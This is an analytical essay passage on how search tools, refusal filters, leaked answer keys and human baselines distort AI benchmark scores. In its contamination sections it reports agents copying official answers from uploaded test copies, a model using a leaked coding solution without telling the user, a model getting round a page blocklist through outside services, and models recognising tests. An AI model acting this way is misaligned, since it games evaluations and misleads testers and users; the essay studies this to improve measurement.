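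Comparisons between companies are harder still. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* describes widespread confusion about which system holds the record, and attributes it partly to leaderboards that exclude tools. Safety filters can also affect a score as much as search does. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model scored 53% while refusing 9% of the questions. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 59.0% without tools. If the testers marked the refusals as wrong, Fable 5 got about 58% of the remaining questions right, so the filters could account for most of the roughly 6-point gap. Mythos 5 gained about as much, 5.5 points, from tools.

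More recent figures appear in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces the table OpenAI published with the model. With tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. As on ARC-AGI-3, the software around the model affects the score, so the gap of about eight points could come from the models, their search tools or the instructions they received.

### Finding an answer or confirming a guess

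BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025, should show the effect of search more clearly. Each question gives a chain of obscure clues that point to one short answer. One asks for the name of a school that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony on a particular occasion in 2003. Typing such a question into a search engine doesn't usually help, but anyone who has the right answer can check it quickly. By mid-2026, Mythos 5 had scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, according to R&D World.

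*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper by researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, examines how much of this success comes from searching. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. Tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which scored lower without tools, also gained more relative to the share of questions it had missed, 62% compared with 51% for MiniMax.

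Each model had four attempts at every question and got credit if any of them was right, so MiniMax's score of 44.5% may overstate its success rate per attempt. If it had the same chance on every question, a rate of about 14% per attempt would produce this score. Because questions differ in difficulty, the real rate is between 14% and 44.5%. Even 14% is high for a test that is meant to require long searches from people.

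The second experiment used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library, in which the test makers had labelled the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed those documents but left the search tool working, so the models could find only irrelevant documents, some of which looked relevant. On average, the six models answered 26.1% of the questions without tools and 6.2% when searching the reduced library. MiniMax's score fell the most, to 8.0%, while Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

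With the evidence removed, *f* in the simple formula is close to zero, so the score is about *k*(1 − *l*). The average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, which means *l* was about 76%. Unlike in the first example, where searching was harmless, here it made the models lose about three quarters of the answers they could have given from memory.

The collapse seems only partly a fault, though *LiveBrowseComp* treats it as one on the grounds that a sound agent should keep a plausible answer when a search turns up nothing. An agent that searches what looks like a complete library and finds no support for its guess has some reason to doubt the guess, and many users would rather it did. The library was also unusually bad, because it contained plenty of decoys and none of the right documents. On the open web, *l* is probably much lower, or search agents would not score as well as they do. Still, the experiment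 shows that a model that can answer a question correctly from memory can get it wrong after searching, which people who add a search tool may not expect.

The researchers also traced where the models got their search terms. For every model, more than half of the queries rested on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. In the later stages of a search, the share was above 60%. When a model retrieved a document that supported the answer, it used that document within the next three steps only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. These rates roughly indicate *u*, though a model might still return to a document it had at first ignored.

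*LiveBrowseComp* argues from this evidence that search agents often use the web to confirm what they already suspect. This can be a reasonable way to search, and it suits BrowseComp because the answers are easy to check. Someone who only wants the right answer needn't mind, but it matters if people use the score to measure how well an agent finds information it doesn't already partly know.

### Facts too new to remember

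To measure that ability, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They took these facts from databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software security flaws, and left out widely covered events. One question starts from a security flaw disclosed in 2026. The solver has to find its severity score, then find a flaw of the same type in an email marketing tool that scored 0.7 points higher, and give the year of that second flaw. The answer is 2020, but a solver couldn't work it out from the clues using only sources published before 2026.

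Three people tried each question with web search, and the researchers dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. They also dropped questions if checkers could find the same evidence on older pages. A separate group then tried questions from BrowseComp and the new test, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. This group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

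All eleven models scored below 2% on the new questions without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with them. GPT-5.4 scored highest and MiniMax M2.5 lowest. The same models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the drops for individual models range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average about 29.

We can use the simple formula to check whether memory explains the whole drop. On the new questions, *k* is almost zero, so a model's score is roughly its *fu*. If we assume that *fu* is the same on BrowseComp and that *l* is zero, we can calculate how much a model must have known beforehand to reach its BrowseComp score. The last column shows how many of the questions with the fixed library six models could actually answer closed-book in four attempts.

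| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Closed-book share needed to explain the drop (calculated) | Closed-book share measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 45% | 44.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 45% | 25.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 52% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 37% | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 43% | 19.7% |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 43% | 21.3% |

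The numbers fit the explanation well for MiniMax. The other five models had only about half the knowledge it requires, or less when counting a single attempt, so something else must have made the new questions harder for them.

One possible explanation is that partial knowledge helps a model search. A model that knows which schools exist in a region, or which databases record a certain kind of event, can write better queries. In that case *f* rises with what a model knows, and the formula is too simple because it treats memory and search as separate. The search engine could also be worse at finding obscure new pages. People did equally well on both tests, which counts against this, but the people who wrote the new questions had trained on BrowseComp questions and aimed to match their difficulty. The researchers say that human searchers don't depend on memory as the models do. This must be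 broadly true, since nobody has read as much as a model, but people also use what they know when they search.

The models' rankings changed less than *LiveBrowseComp* suggests. The same three models, Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lead on both BrowseComp and the new questions. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between BrowseComp and a Chinese test of the same type is higher, at 0.87, but with only eleven models the difference could easily be chance. DeepSeek v3.2 moved the most, from last on BrowseComp to sixth on the new questions.

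All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, and the researchers tested them all with one simple setup that lacked the methods commercial agents use to manage long searches, so current agents would probably do better. Once developers train new models on text from 2026, the facts will no longer be new to them, and the test will again measure memory as well as search unless somebody replaces the questions.

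### How long the answers take

The original idea was a machine that could answer almost instantly because it could reach its stored text that quickly. The lookup itself is now that fast. CompactDS searches 1.9 billion passages in less than a second on one computer, and even in 2011 Watson needed only a few seconds to search its store and choose an answer.

Today's highest-scoring models usually take much longer to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for factual knowledge and on HLE-Diamond. At its highest effort setting, it takes an average of 232 seconds to begin its answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It writes about 103 tokens per second, so if it reasons at the same speed, it produces roughly 24,000 tokens before the answer starts.

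The model also needs 44.1 minutes for an average task in the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models. That figure is a poor guide to the time a quiz question takes, because the index includes long assignments in programming and office work. Users can choose lower effort settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price. If nearly all of the wait is reasoning, fast mode would shorten it to about a minute and a half.

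A small model can answer the question about oleander from memory in a second or two. Harder questions take minutes because the model has to work out what it needs to know, compare what it finds and check its reasoning. Faster retrieval would save little time, because the lookup is already a tiny part of that work.

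## When a search finds the test's own questions and answers

When a model scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with a search tool, some of the gain may come from searches that found the exam's own questions and answers. Test makers usually publish these so that other researchers can repeat their measurements. People then copy the files, print examples in papers and argue about them online. An agent that can't answer a question may search for part of its text, and search engines are very good at finding pages with the same unusual wording, which may include a copy of the test with the answers.

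Researchers call it search-time contamination when a search finds a test's own questions and answers. An answer key helps a system only with the questions it contains, so a score that comes from one is very weak evidence of how well the system would answer other questions on the subject.

The test's questions may also have been in the model's training data. The model may retain little of a page that appeared there once among trillions of words, but nobody can reliably remove the page's influence without retraining the model. When the model finds the page during the test, it can use the full text, but the search leaves a log, so testers can read it, block the page and run the question again. Contamination in training raises the closed-book score, which tends to make search look less useful than it is, while search-time contamination raises only the open-book score and makes search look more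 useful.

### Matching web addresses

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Working at Scale AI, one of the makers of HLE, they ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA, and recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved. They then used a short program to look for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

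The program is crude. For HLE, it flags any Hugging Face address that contains the letters "hle". As printed, it would flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address and miss one with "HLE" in capitals. It also can't find copies on other websites.

With this method, Han and colleagues found contamination in about 3.4% of HLE questions for all three agents, in 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions, and in 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA attempts. In one log, an agent worked out an answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in an uploaded copy of the exam, and gave that one instead. On HLE, one agent scored over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on uncontaminated ones, and another scored 20 points higher.

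To check whether the questions with leaked answers were simply easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leaks raised the whole HLE score by about half a point, since they affected so few questions. Han and colleagues say that leaks on this scale can be decisive on a test like HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by just 2.2 points. Half a point would not have reversed that lead, but it could decide a near tie.

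The true effect was probably larger, because Hugging Face isn't the only source of leaks. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before each test came out, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell further below normal. Some of the excluded pages may have contained legitimate new information, and the date filter was unreliable for pages without a recorded date. Even so, the agents scored well above what they did without search, so answer keys can't explain most of what search added.

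These rates also come from one company's agents in the spring of 2025. When Han and colleagues tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, those agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspected that those companies' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Three grades of leakage

A web address alone doesn't show whether the agent saw an answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the pages' contents and distinguished three grades of leakage.

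- **Metadata leakage** means that the search results include an address that points to a test or to a site known for exam questions. The agent hasn't opened the page yet. A program detects this by matching addresses against a list of site names and keywords.
- **Question-context leakage** means that the agent has opened a page with the question's wording, or the article behind it, but not the official answer. The program finds the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length. If a question has 200 characters and the page repeats 150 of them in a row, the overlap is 75%.
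- **Answer leakage** means that the page has both the question and its official answer. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges this. It must find long passages of the question word for word, with the answer attached to them. A similar case about a patient of a different age doesn't count.

The metadata grade is very loose. Its keywords include "question" and "test", so an ordinary medical page about blood tests could match. This grade flagged 30% to 74% of the questions, depending on the test. The answer grade is much more reliable. When people checked it on 160 questions, every case it flagged was a real leak, but it missed about one leak in six.

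Wang and colleagues chose medical tests because exam-preparation sites copy medical questions widely. MedQA comes from the American licensing exam and MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate training. MedXpertQA has harder questions with ten options each. Medbullets consists of practice cases that a study site posted on Twitter. HLE-149 contains 149 carefully checked biology and chemistry questions from HLE, and the last test is the medical part of MMLU. The researchers ran all 6,803 questions from the six tests on Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba that shows every step of its work.

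The last column below estimates how the agent would have scored with search if we leave out every question whose answer leaked.

| Test | Questions with a leaked answer | Search off | Search on | Accuracy once the answer had leaked | Search on, leaked questions left out (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 97% | 91.1% |
| MMLU, medical | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 98% | 94.6% |
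| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 95% | 84.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.4% | 40.6% | 74% | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 100% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 89% | 75.8% |

An agent that sees the official answer nearly always uses it. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was right 19% of the time just before a search leaked the official answer and 79% of the time one step later, counting steps with no answer as wrong. On MedXpertQA, the agent got only 17 of 23 leaked questions right, although Wang and colleagues write that accuracy after a leak exceeds 95% however hard the test is. Copying can go wrong because websites sometimes list the options in a different order, so "C" on the page may be "A" in the test.

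But most of the gain from search doesn't depend on leaked answers. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, and leaked questions could account for at most one of those points. On MedMCQA, nearly a quarter of the answers leaked, but the agent with search still scored 12 points higher on the remaining questions than it had on the whole test without search.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions with no suspicious addresses. That comparison counts every suspicious address as a leak. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so copying can't have added more than 2.0 points. The rest of the gap may well be chance, because the groups with and without suspicious addresses had only 72 and 77 questions. By the same subtraction, contamination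 would have lowered the scores on MedQA and MedMCQA by 1.5 and 2.9 points.

### Whether leaked questions are as hard as the others

The 4% estimate and the last column of the table assume that questions with and without leaks are equally difficult. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

Leaked questions may be harder than the others. An agent that knows an answer may stop after one or two searches, while an agent that is stuck keeps searching, and each search is another chance to find the test. The results for question-context leakage, where the agent finds a question's wording but not its answer, fit this explanation. On MedMCQA, the agent was right 62% of the time in these cases, compared with 90% when it met no leakage of any kind. The agent probably pastes the whole question into a search when other searches have failed.

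They could also be easier. The questions that study sites copy most often tend to be old and standard, and the model may have seen them in training.

The estimate for MedMCQA depends heavily on this assumption. If the agent would have got 85% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, as it did on the rest, then the leaks added about 2.4 points to its score. If the leaked questions were as hard as those in the 62% group, the leaks added about 8 points, and if they were as easy as those in the 90% group, about 1 point. The plausible range therefore extends to twice the published maximum.

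Rerunning the same questions with the leaks blocked avoids this problem, because each question is compared with itself. When Han and colleagues compared contaminated GPQA questions with clean ones, they saw no benefit from the leaks. But when they blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, one of the agents did worse, so the leaks had been helping it.

### A leak that hardly changed the score

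Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research to see whether commercial systems have the same problem. It opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. The rate for Tongyi Deep Research on the full MedQA test was under 3%. The two rates were counted differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that leakage depends heavily on the agent and its search engine.

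Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it. Leaked answers were available for most of the questions, but they can have added little to the score, because the model answered nearly all the questions correctly without search. The share of questions that leak is therefore a poor measure of how much leakage inflates a score. The same leakage could have added tens of points on a test where Gemini answered a fifth of the questions correctly without search.

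Another commercial agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, rather than the open web. Wang and colleagues then tried it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, and found leaks for most of the questions, though they give the rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another. Whether all of these cases should count as contamination is debatable, since a doctor with a research question would want the agent to find the study that answers it.

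### How much of MMLU is on the web

An agent can copy a test only if the test is online. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) checked whether MMLU's questions are. They took nine questions from each of its 57 subjects, 513 in all, searched the web for the first 150 characters of each, and read the short extracts from the top five results.

A question counted as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the extracts and the correct answer appeared there word for word. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. For 25.3% of the questions, the correct answer appeared in the extracts, with or without the question's wording.

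Many MMLU answers are short phrases or numbers that could appear on a page by accident, and a page that only explains the subject will often contain the answer too, so the second figure doesn't show that an agent could copy a quarter of the answers. The first figure is better evidence, though it may be too low because the extracts are short and the rule misses reworded questions. The rates for single subjects mean little, since even the highest, 66.7% for philosophy, is six questions out of nine.

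Reddy M and Karmakar also say that contamination raises scores by about four points on average, but they did not measure this. They multiplied a typical accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and then by a fixed 0.4. For the whole sample, that is 0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4, or about 0.04. The formula would give the same result for a model that had never seen an MMLU question.

An earlier audit, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), did compare scores. It used web searches to look for six multiple-choice tests online and found contamination rates from 1% to 47%. Models generally did significantly better on the contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. The presence of test questions and answers on the web makes copying possible, but it doesn't show that any model copied or remembered the answers.

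Reddy M and Karmakar also tried to test memory directly. They removed one word from each question and asked six models, working without search, to supply it. The models often succeeded, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because the missing word can often be guessed from context. For example, someone could complete "What is the poisonous ___ in Oleander plants?" without having seen the question. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, and the models' average accuracy fell by 7 points. The drop could be a sign of memorisation, but indirect questions are also harder to understand.

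### Keeping the answers out of reach

Test makers have long tried to keep their questions out of training data, but their methods do little against search. They may put a unique code in the test's files so that developers can find and remove the files, or make people register before downloading the test. Han and colleagues found that people had uploaded open copies of HLE and GPQA anyway, sometimes after removing the code.

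Developers can instead block the pages. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 prints the blocklist Anthropic used for HLE. Its more than 70 entries include all of Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, seven addresses of one web archive, code search sites, a translation service through which a model could read a blocked page, and the *Nature* paper that describes the exam. The list is specific to HLE and will need new entries whenever somebody posts the questions elsewhere. It also blocks whole sites that contain much legitimate material.

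A list of blocked pages works only if the model can't get around it. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted tool for opening web addresses could run its own code on outside services and use them to make any web request. For HLE, Anthropic therefore let the model open only addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on pages it had opened.

Anthropic also has another model, Claude Opus 5, read the record of every attempt and flag any that seem to have taken an answer from the exam. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong. Testers need to read the record because the final answer may not reveal the copying. In a separate test, where solutions to coding tasks were hidden in the supplied files, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A model may also recognise the test it is taking, which makes its behaviour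 there a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Reviews can miss leaks, and marking every question with a confirmed leak as wrong can make the score too low. With an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that its first review had overlooked some leaks. When it reran 11 flagged questions with the leaks blocked, the model still got eight right, so marking all 11 wrong would have made the score eight questions too low. Rerunning the questions is fairer but takes more work.

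Another solution is to disconnect the agent from the web and give it a sealed collection of documents. Chen et al. (2026) built a version of BrowseComp this way. They argue that scores from the live web are hard to compare, because pages change and search companies don't disclose how they rank results. With a sealed collection, every agent searches the same documents, and testers can change the search method while keeping the model the same. In some cases, a better search method doubled an agent's accuracy. But such a test doesn't show how well an agent copes with the web, which has far more pages and far more useless material. A restricted collection can also contain the answers if the test makers took their questions from it, as Valyu's results on PubMedQA show.

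Test makers can also keep the questions or their answers private. In October 2026, when Artificial Analysis adopted HLE-Diamond, it reported that 60% of its index now relied on tests with private questions or answers, a majority for the first time. It also removed all public questions from the scored version of AA-Omniscience, its own knowledge test. But outsiders can't check private material for mistakes. FutureHouse and Alibaba found the faulty answers in HLE only because the exam was public. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by publishing a separate set of AA-Omniscience questions, chosen so that models get similar results on the public and private sets. Outsiders still have to trust that the private set is equally sound.

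Private questions may not stay private if search agents take the test, since an agent may send parts of a question to outside search engines and websites. *Search-Time Data Contamination* warns that publishing agents' logs can spread the questions further. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the problem could grow by itself, because each test run may leave traces on the web that search engines index and later agents find. This could continue after a model's training ends, when the text it trained on is fixed.

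Questions about very recent facts, like those in *LiveBrowseComp*, avoid old answer keys, but models may have already seen even questions that are replaced every month. The ArXivMath test takes new problems from mathematics papers every month. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the June 2026 problems, the latest available, and it scored 91.3% without tools. But the model's training data also ran to June 2026, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model had already seen some of the papers.

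## Which human comparison is fair

Even if no answers leak, a score can't show that a model beats people unless people have taken the test too. Their score, called a human baseline, is hard to interpret without details of who they were and how they were tested, because the same model can look brilliant or mediocre depending on these choices. The people may be crowd workers or professors, working alone or in a panel, with or without the web. They may have minutes or a week, and their pay may or may not depend on accuracy.

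### An expert who does not exist

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has two very different human baselines. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. Each question has four options, so someone who knew 13% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same.

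The other baseline, 89.8%, is an estimate of how experts would score, since no experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on the real exams the questions came from, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess". They then combined these figures into a single estimate, but the method is too rough to justify reporting it to a tenth of a percentage point.

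The expert score is a composite of many specialists, each counted only in their own field. Suppose a single specialist scores 90% in one subject and matches the crowd workers' 34.5% in the other 56. The specialist's average is (90 + 56 × 34.5)/57, or about 35.5%, one point above the crowd workers. To match the 43.9% that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored in 2020, the specialist would need to score 90% in about ten subjects.

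This example underestimates specialists, because some subjects are at school level and most specialists would beat the crowd workers in them. But even a specialist who scored 60% in every subject but their own would average only 60.5%, almost 30 points below the composite expert.

A model can therefore beat every living person on the whole exam without beating the composite expert. If it scored 80% in every subject, it would probably beat anyone alive overall but lose to a top specialist in most subjects. The best models have now passed the composite expert too, since *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* puts them above 90%. Even with an average that high, specialists may still do better in a few subjects.

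Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, explains why a language model should resemble a composite expert. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that learns to predict their writing will write like a hydrologist about water and like an entomologist about insects. It could beat both experts on an exam that covers both subjects without knowing more than either does about their own. The argument fails where the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham notes, for example, that the model will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

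A model can also gain by averaging out people's mistakes. If the true answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 114, they are off by 10 and 14, but their average is off by only 2. Cunningham adds three less certain advantages. A model might combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone, start from better assumptions about the world, or use knowledge that people apply but can't put into words.

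He then distinguishes four meanings of "superhuman":

- The machine's error is smaller than the average person's error.
- Its error is smaller than the error of everyone's average answer.
- Its error is smaller than that of the best single person.
- Its error is smaller than that of whoever does best on each particular question.

In Cunningham's view, a model can meet the first three standards just by combining specialists and averaging out mistakes, but it needs one of the less certain advantages to meet the fourth. MMLU's expert estimate is an easier version of the fourth standard because it changes the human comparison with each subject rather than each question, and uses the 95th percentile rather than the best score. A model could therefore meet it by imitation alone.

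People also write the answer keys, and mistakes in them, like those in Humanity's Last Exam, limit what any of these comparisons can detect.

### What open books do for people

MMLU's estimate of expert performance uses scores from medical students who took their exam without web access, while many models can search the web. Research on students gives some idea of how much an expert baseline might change if people could also use books.

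*STEM exam performance* (Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues, 2024) combined eight studies of university students in medicine, chemistry, psychology and similar subjects. Students scored 5.9 points out of 100 higher in open-book exams than in closed-book ones (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.0). Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and three studies found no significant difference. In the studies closest to a controlled experiment, the gain was 3.8 points. In the others, some of the gain may come from cheating or from sitting the exam at home unsupervised.

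A small trial with nursing students fits this pattern. Joseph, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations*, gave 30 students an open-book test on reviving newborn babies and 30 others a closed-book one. The open-book group scored 13 on average, and the closed-book group scored 10.

A model that scores three or four points higher than experts working without references might therefore lose that lead if the experts could look things up. However, these figures come from students who had studied for the exam, so they may not apply to someone who knows nothing about the subject.

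*Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, a comparison of medical school exams, reports that students with open books did better on recall questions and also on questions that test understanding or application. Some students may have found answers on the internet, and others may have understood the problem but forgotten one fact they needed to solve it. Retrieval also raises language models' scores on physics and mathematics questions, possibly for similar reasons.

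Looking things up takes time, so a fair open-book baseline needs a longer time limit. The review *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* cites research in which students took 10% to 60% longer on open-book exams. If testers give people the web but only a minute per question, the web will hardly raise their scores.

Open books can also change what people learn. In a field experiment with 51 students, *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, some students took practice tests with their materials and others without. On nine related questions in a later exam, the closed-book group got 61% right and the open-book group 48%. The groups did not differ significantly on 21 unrelated questions. The experiment was small, but the gap was large. It suggests that people who are used to having references may do worse without them, so a closed-book baseline depends partly on how its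 participants studied.

Average scores don't show whether the same people score highest with and without search. Suppose one student knows 80% of the answers and another knows 60%. If each finds a quarter of the answers they don't know, they score 85% and 70%, so the order stays the same and the gap narrows. But if the weaker student is a much better searcher and finds 70% of the missing answers, that student scores 88% and overtakes the other. The best person to compare with a search agent may therefore not be the best person to compare with a closed-book model.

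### Researchers against a search agent

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the more careful comparisons in which people had references. FutureHouse tested a search agent, PaperQA2, on 248 multiple-choice questions about recent scientific papers. The question writers chose findings that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and preferably in no other paper. Test-takers could also answer that they had insufficient information.

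Nine people who had or were studying for doctorates in biology or a related science each answered some of the questions. They had about a week for a set of 20 to 40 and could use any website and their universities' journal subscriptions. FutureHouse asked them not to use AI tools but couldn't check. It paid them $3 to $12 per question, depending partly on how many they got right.

The researchers answered 67.7% of all questions correctly and PaperQA2 answered 66.0%, which is not a significant difference. PaperQA2 had higher precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, at 85.2% against 73.8%. The word "superhuman" in the paper's title rests partly on this higher precision. Together, the two measures can be used to estimate how many of every hundred questions each group answered correctly, answered incorrectly or left unanswered.

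| Test-taker | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Researchers | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 was more precise because it declined to answer more often. The researchers had good reason to guess because FutureHouse paid a bonus for each correct answer and deducted nothing for a wrong one. If they had declined as often as PaperQA2 by withholding their least certain answers, and a quarter of the withheld answers were right, their precision would have been about 82%, closing most of the gap. PaperQA2 may still have been slightly better at choosing which questions to decline, but the payment scheme probably explains much of its lead.

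The nine people's accuracy also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the best of them probably did much better than PaperQA2. Part of that spread is luck, because each person answered only some of the questions. PaperQA2 used models from 2024, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the payment scheme would have the same effect with a newer model.

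Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which are about laboratory methods and how to find out why an experiment has failed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions require images, and the report's results cover only the other 107. A model's score on those 107 can't fairly be compared with a human score on the whole test unless the questions with images are as hard as those without.

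The *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses a similar test about pathogens that could be used as weapons. The test's human reference score comes from experts who answered only the questions chosen for them, so it represents another composite expert. Unlike MMLU's estimate, it comes from people who took the test. This baseline makes sense if the worry is that a model could give one person the knowledge of a whole panel of specialists, but it would be misleading as a measure of what a single virologist knows.

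### Quiz contests after Watson

Watson's speed on the buzzer made its victory hard to interpret, and later organisers tried to design fairer contests. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that limited the storage a question-answering system could use, including its program, text and weights. The winning systems then played a team of trivia experts on 50 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question had up to three phases, and each phase gave both sides more resources.

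| Phase | People | Machine | Points | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One player buzzes in from memory | Up to 500 MiB | 3 | People, clearly |
| 2 | The team talks for 30 seconds | Up to 6 GiB | 2 | Machines, slightly |
| 3 | The team talks for 30 seconds and sees search results | Unlimited storage | 1 | Only four questions got this far |

A panel has a large advantage over one person. Eight people who each knew 30% of the answers, independently of one another, would between them know 94%. Real teammates know many of the same things and have to recognise which teammate is right, so the benefit is smaller. The match doesn't show how much smaller, because the second phase included only questions that neither side had answered in the first.

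The human team was also exceptional. It included several professors and trivia champions and had placed first among five teams in a preliminary round. Only two of those teams had beaten the organisers' basic systems, which were weaker than those in the final. A typical team of quiz enthusiasts would probably have lost to the winning machines.

One of the 500 MiB entries used the crudest kind of retrieval. It stored about 2.3 million questions that a program had written from Wikipedia, each with its answer, and returned the answer to the stored question most like the new one. Human judges marked 39% of its answers as definitely correct, compared with 67% for the best system with unlimited storage. Min and colleagues examined 50 of the smaller system's mistakes on practice questions and found that it had matched the wrong stored question in 47 of them.

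Limiting storage makes the machine's memory finite, as a person's is, but nobody knows how many megabytes would match a trivia champion's memory, so pairing one player with 500 MiB was arbitrary. If the organisers had chosen 50 MiB or 5 GiB, the result of the first phase might have been very different.

Marking can also favour one side. The two best systems each scored 54% when checked automatically against the answer key, but 66% and 67% when marked by human judges, because the key often left out other correct wordings. Marking people by hand and machines automatically would therefore underestimate these machines by about 12 points. For the match, a human judge researched the answers and applied the usual rules of trivia to both sides.

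Most later matches used quizbowl, in which players can interrupt a question as its clues get easier. In a 2019 match described in *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), four *Jeopardy!* champions beat QANTA, a University of Maryland system, by 190 to 160. One of the champions, Roger Craig, thought his team would have won about 60% of repeated matches. According to the project's website, undergraduates took on the champions that day with a system less high-powered than others in the project. The result therefore underestimates what the best machines of 2019 could do.

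Craig recalled that the machine was good at plain facts but sometimes failed on "squishy questions", which need lateral thinking. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, tested this idea on a much larger scale, with answers from 155 quizbowl players and about 70 systems. Their statistical model, CAIMIRA, estimates five separate skills for each player or system. It also estimates how difficult each question is on each skill and how relevant each skill is to it. The relevances for a question add up to 1. The predicted chance of a correct answer is:

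chance = σ( Σ relevance × (skill − difficulty) )

Σ sums over the five skills, and σ turns any number into a probability. For example, it turns 0 into 50% and 2 into 88%.

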